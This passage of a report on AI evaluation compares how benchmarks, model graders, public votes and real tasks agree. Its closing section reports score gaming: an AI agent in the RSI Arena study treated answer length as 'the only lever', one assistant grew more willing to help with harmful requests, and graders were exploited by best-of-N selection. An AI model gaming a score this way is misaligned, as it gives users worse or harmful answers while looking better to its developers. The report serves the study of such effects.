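The three models date from 2024. A current model may ask about missing symptoms and state its conclusion more clearly, so we can't assume the gap is still the same size. Poor reasoning also explains only part of the gap, since the models had the medical knowledge and the participants had the facts of the case.

Programming offers a similar example. METR notes that experienced open-source developers in its early 2025 study worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Benchmark scores do not include the time people spend instructing a model and correcting its work.

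### What else affects the score

A downstream score measures a whole system, including the software that gives the model its tools and controls when it stops. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that Epoch upgraded this software significantly in February 2026, so a model tested after that date may have an advantage over one tested before. In *Into the Unknown*, most models ran in their developers' software, and the team relaunched an agent up to five times so that it could review and continue its work.

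The software around a model affects its success to varying degrees. Ríos-García and colleagues ran every model in two set-ups and found that the choice between them accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But both set-ups were simple loops with the same tools, so more elaborate software could still have a larger effect.

Knowledge is another confound, because a model that lacks a fact may fail however well it reasons. To separate the two, Ríos-García and colleagues wrote short questions for each field, some testing the facts its tasks required and others testing the kinds of inference. Differences in reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from only three models. In planning chemical syntheses, two of the three effectively lacked the necessary knowledge, and someone who saw only their low scores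 might have blamed their reasoning. Some tasks avoid this problem by requiring almost no special knowledge. In one of the study's tasks, for example, the agent has to work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

Realistic tasks also require a lot of expert work and computing time. The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, at 40 hours each. The agents in *Into the Unknown* ran for a total of 1,943 hours, some of them on machines with eight high-end graphics processors. These demands keep the number of tasks small, which makes the scores less precise. They also delay publication. METR published its comparison about five months after the release of the newest model it covered. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, so a careful study may describe models that few people still use.

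A model can also get a good result from a poor process. It may reproduce a memorised patch, ignore its evidence or make a lucky forecast, and the same system may fail the next time. Ríos-García and colleagues found that, on the two chemical tasks that required testing hypotheses, the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

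## How far the three kinds of measurement agree

Two methods can agree on the order of models, the verdict on each answer, or the size of the improvement from one model to the next. They can agree on one of these and disagree on another. The lenient grader in the earlier example, which passed one in eight flawed proofs, ranked models in the correct order but accepted many wrong proofs. It would also report a rise from 20% to 80% correct as a rise from 30% to 82.5%. An answer key with 2% wrong entries gives the right verdict on nearly every answer, but it can still reverse the order of two models whose scores are one percentage point apart.

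### Verdicts and rankings

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on verdicts and on rankings with the same data. They took 4,000 votes from Arena, in which people had chosen between answers by nine models, and asked five model graders to make the same choices. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

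Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that two pairs are reversed.

| Grader | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Agreement with the human ranking (tau) | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

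Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost exactly as they did overall. Its kappa is low partly because each vote is one person's opinion. The sample also left out human ties, so every tie Gemini called counted as a disagreement.

Averaging a grader's verdicts removes random disagreements with people, but not a consistent bias. People had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models, and 25 verdicts per pair were enough for Flash-Lite and Haiku each to match that preference reliably in 22 of them. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, and in 16 of the 23 pairs it did not reliably match the human preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. These figures measure agreement with people's preferences, so they do not show which grader was most often correct.

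Verdicts on single answers also provide little evidence about a ranking, because a better model does not give a better answer every time. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had a language model score the accuracy of more than 250,000 Arena answers. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in those scores. The rest was variation among answers by the same model.

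### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

To find out whether commonsense benchmarks predict success on other tasks that need common sense, Gevers and Daelemans used four of them:

- WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word refers to.
- HellaSwag asks how an everyday scene continues.
- Social IQA asks about people's motives and reactions.
- Physical IQA asks how objects can be used.

They also used a repaired version of each, with either the bad questions removed or the wording changed. They ran 23 models from six families on all eight benchmarks and on eight tasks.

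Gevers and Daelemans mainly tested whether benchmark scores help to predict results for an unfamiliar family of models. They fitted a formula to five families and used it to predict the sixth family's results, first from the models' size and their scores on three tests of grammar, mathematics and science, then with the commonsense scores added. They measured task performance by accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare and common answer categories equal weight.

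| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Were the predictions any use with commonsense scores added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken person believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical actions is plausible | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Slightly |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | On one measure only |
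| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one measure only |
| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | 60 | On one measure only |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

With the commonsense scores, the formula explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on False Beliefs and 45% on TRIP. Without them, it explained 4% on TRIP and did worse on False Beliefs than predicting the average accuracy for every model.

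In a second analysis, Gevers and Daelemans allowed for model size, model family and the three control tests, and no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, this analysis could easily miss a real relationship, so it does not disprove the successful predictions. But much of the agreement may come from the models' general ability.

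The rankings agreed poorly. Averaged over the eight tasks, the benchmarks' rank correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six positions out of 23, compared with 7.7 if the models were shuffled at random. The top three models on a benchmark and on a task had at most about one model in common. On Implicature, models with better commonsense scores tended to have lower macro-F1 scores.

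Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors of performance on the tasks. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth, WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, was a worse predictor. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, while WinoWhat's was 0.35. Benchmarks also correlated less, on average, with tasks from their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas.

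All 23 models were open-weight models from 2022 to 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The "downstream" tasks were also small test sets. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model's score has a standard error of about nine points, which would weaken any correlation. The study is therefore good evidence against treating these benchmarks as measures of one broad skill, but it provides little evidence about how well benchmarks predict useful work by current models. Studies closer to real use have compared verdicts instead of rankings, and they also found large gaps. For example, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed their tests, and patients got much less from a model than its own test results suggested.

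### One dominant factor

Agreement is much stronger among the benchmarks on current leaderboards. Zhu analysed a July 2026 snapshot covering twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, and the rest cover subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with a score on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, and the average was 0.79.

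Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such a pattern. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Earlier studies found something similar. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from work published in 2023 and 2024, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models.

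A dominant factor summarises correlations and need not correspond to a single ability inside the models. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a dominant factor even if the abilities were separate. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be nothing or a fall of more than 30 points. Removing the trend also removes real progress, so the adjusted factor is not a purer measure of ability.

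Zhu then ran two tests on the four work-like benchmarks, with rules fixed in advance, and got opposite results. The structural test checks whether these benchmarks have a factor of their own. It keeps a second factor only if it is larger than random data of the same dimensions would usually produce. The second factor measured 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so the test found no distinct factor.

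The predictive test leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the work-like scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, which is evidence for more than one dimension.

The tests give different results because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to be distinguishable from noise, while a modest gain in prediction can show up if it is consistent. The results also conflict less than they appear to. Using three factors improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks by at least as much, so the extra structure isn't specific to paid work. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data worse.

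A buyer can therefore use one overall index to capture most of the differences between models on these tests. All twelve measures were benchmarks, so this is not evidence that the index predicts how well a model will do a particular job.

### What a correlation of 0.8 permits

A correlation of 0.8 sounds close to agreement, but it leaves room for many reversals. If the scores on two tests follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of model pairs that the tests put in opposite orders is

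share reversed = arccos(r) / π

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.8 this is 0.64 / 3.14, or 20%, so the tests disagree about which model is better for one pair in five.

The two tests mostly disagree about the order of models with similar scores. When one model leads another by two standard deviations on the first test, the second test reverses their order only 3% of the time, compared with 41% when the lead is a quarter of a standard deviation. People choosing a model usually compare the best few, and the tests are least likely to agree on those.

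The correlation itself also falls when the models are similar. Suppose that each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent component specific to the test, and that this component has a standard deviation of five points on both tests.

| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between the tests | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 33% |
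| 2.5 points | 0.20 | 44% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows, and only the group of models differs. A study that mixes weak old models with strong new ones will therefore report higher agreement than a study of the current leading models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation among four benchmarks of 0.90 for models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 0.43 for models released from September 2024 onwards. The first group had eight models and the second only four, so the fall could be due to chance. It could also reflect real specialisation, since reasoning models improved most at mathematics and science.

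### Benchmark scores and public votes

Public votes agree with benchmarks about as well as many benchmarks agree with each other. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Arena. The ranking by votes had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark results (38 models) and 0.79 with Arena's ranking (49 models). Correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.75 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.38 for a programming test that covered only ten of the models.

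Answers with more bold text won more often, but adjusting for formatting did not bring votes closer to benchmarks. When Zilinskas and colleagues made this adjustment, the correlation between votes and Epoch AI's index went from 0.72 to 0.70, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clear formatting may be part of what makes an answer good, in which case the adjustment removes useful information along with the bias.

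Correcting for style can still change an individual model's rank greatly. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Neither model was in the comparison with Epoch AI's index, so that comparison cannot show whether these moves were improvements.

Benchmarks can also correlate well with human votes overall even when some of them individually do not. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant. They tested the results on 20 benchmarks and asked people to compare the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. Overall benchmark progress correlated with the human ratings at 0.73. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, on which a language model grades chat answers, but 0.10 and −0.30 for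 two mathematics contests. The assistant that scored best on the AIME contest came eighth in the human ratings. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of room for an answer.

The agents then received people's votes on their assistants and had three more days to improve them, which tested the third kind of agreement. Changes in benchmark progress and changes in human ratings correlated at −0.19. One assistant gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Another gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18, mostly because it stopped putting answers where the scoring program looked for them. With ten assistants, this correlation is compatible with a moderate positive relationship, and most benchmark scores barely moved, so there was little change to compare. Even so, the strong correlation before the extra training did not help predict which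 assistants would improve.

People also want different things from an answer. Fradkin and colleagues estimated voters' preferences from Arena data and simulated a service that picks the answer each user would like best for each question. They estimated that users would prefer its choices to those of the best single model 65% of the time, although the models it chose had lower benchmark scores on average (63 against 70). Voters still valued accuracy more than any other quality.

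### The pairs of methods side by side

Any figure for agreement with people depends on who did the judging. Narayanan (2026) compared one model grader with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. The grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five paid members of the public. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so careless rating does not explain the difference.

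People may also disagree too much for any model grader to match them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, the best grader's rank correlation with the human annotators was 0.33. The annotators' exact scores agreed only slightly more than chance (0.09 to 0.14). The three model graders agreed with each other much more, at 0.41, which shows that they shared a standard, though it may not be the right one.

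The table gives the most informative figure for each pair of methods.

| Methods | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key and expert | Accuracy fell by 8% for one model and almost 30% for another | Right answers alone against right answers with a valid proof, in the Open Proof Corpus (2025) |
| Model grader and expert, mathematics | Correlation of 0.93 | Average marks of 14 models on advanced olympiad problems (Luong and colleagues) |
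| Model grader and expert, summaries | Correlation of 0.43–0.61 | Scores for individual summaries (Narayanan) |
| Benchmark and downstream task | Average rank correlation of 0.25–0.38 | Rankings of 23 small models on commonsense benchmarks and eight test sets (Gevers and Daelemans) |
| Benchmark and benchmark, including work-like ones | Average rank correlation of 0.79 | Rankings of 96 configurations on twelve benchmarks (Zhu) |
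| Preference vote and benchmark | Rank correlation of 0.72 | Rankings of 38 models by French voters and by Epoch AI's index (Zilinskas and colleagues) |
| Preference vote and benchmark, changes | Rank correlation of −0.19 | Improvement of ten assistants after further training (Huang and colleagues) |

The rows measure different kinds of agreement among different models, so they do not show which pair of methods agrees best. For example, the 0.93 for mathematics comes from comparing averages over many proofs, while the figure for summaries comes from comparing individual scores. The evidence is weakest for downstream tasks, because no study here ranks many current models both by benchmark score and by the value of their work to the people who wanted it.

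### When a score becomes a training target

All these correlations describe models as they were when somebody measured them. They can break down once a developer trains a model to raise one of the scores, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model can write three answers, and the score rewards quality but also some irrelevant appeal, such as a confident tone:

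score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal

| Answer | Quality | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The better of A and B has the higher score, but C, the worst answer, has the highest score of all. If the model almost never writes C, a tester will mostly see A and B, so the score will look sound. Training that rewards the score will nevertheless make C more common.

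Choosing among many attempts can have the same effect without any training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) demonstrates this with a trained grader that picked the one it scored highest from N attempts. As N grew, the scores of the chosen attempts kept rising, but their true quality peaked at about 512 attempts and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, because a larger pool contains more answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. When a program selected attempts by running them, quality rose steadily to 0.83. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described the same pattern for models trained on predicted human ratings, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

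*RSI Arena* shows how this can begin. Longer answers won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. One agent studied its votes, concluded that length was "the only lever", and pushed its assistant towards longer answers. Some of the added length was probably a real improvement, since the lowest-rated assistant had been giving very short answers and gained the most when it began writing longer ones. Another assistant gained rating points without a change in length. Human ratings adjusted for length and formatting rose for eight of the ten assistants, but benchmark scores hardly changed, and one assistant became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The agents also had extra training time, so the votes may not have caused all of these changes.

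Developers can monitor whether the training score still agrees with a better measure of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models for legal reasoning, repeatedly calculates the correlation between the two over the most recent stretch of training. A correlation near 1 means that the score is still a good guide to quality, and a drift towards zero is a warning that it is becoming less reliable. This works only if the developer keeps collecting the better measure during training and does not train on it too.
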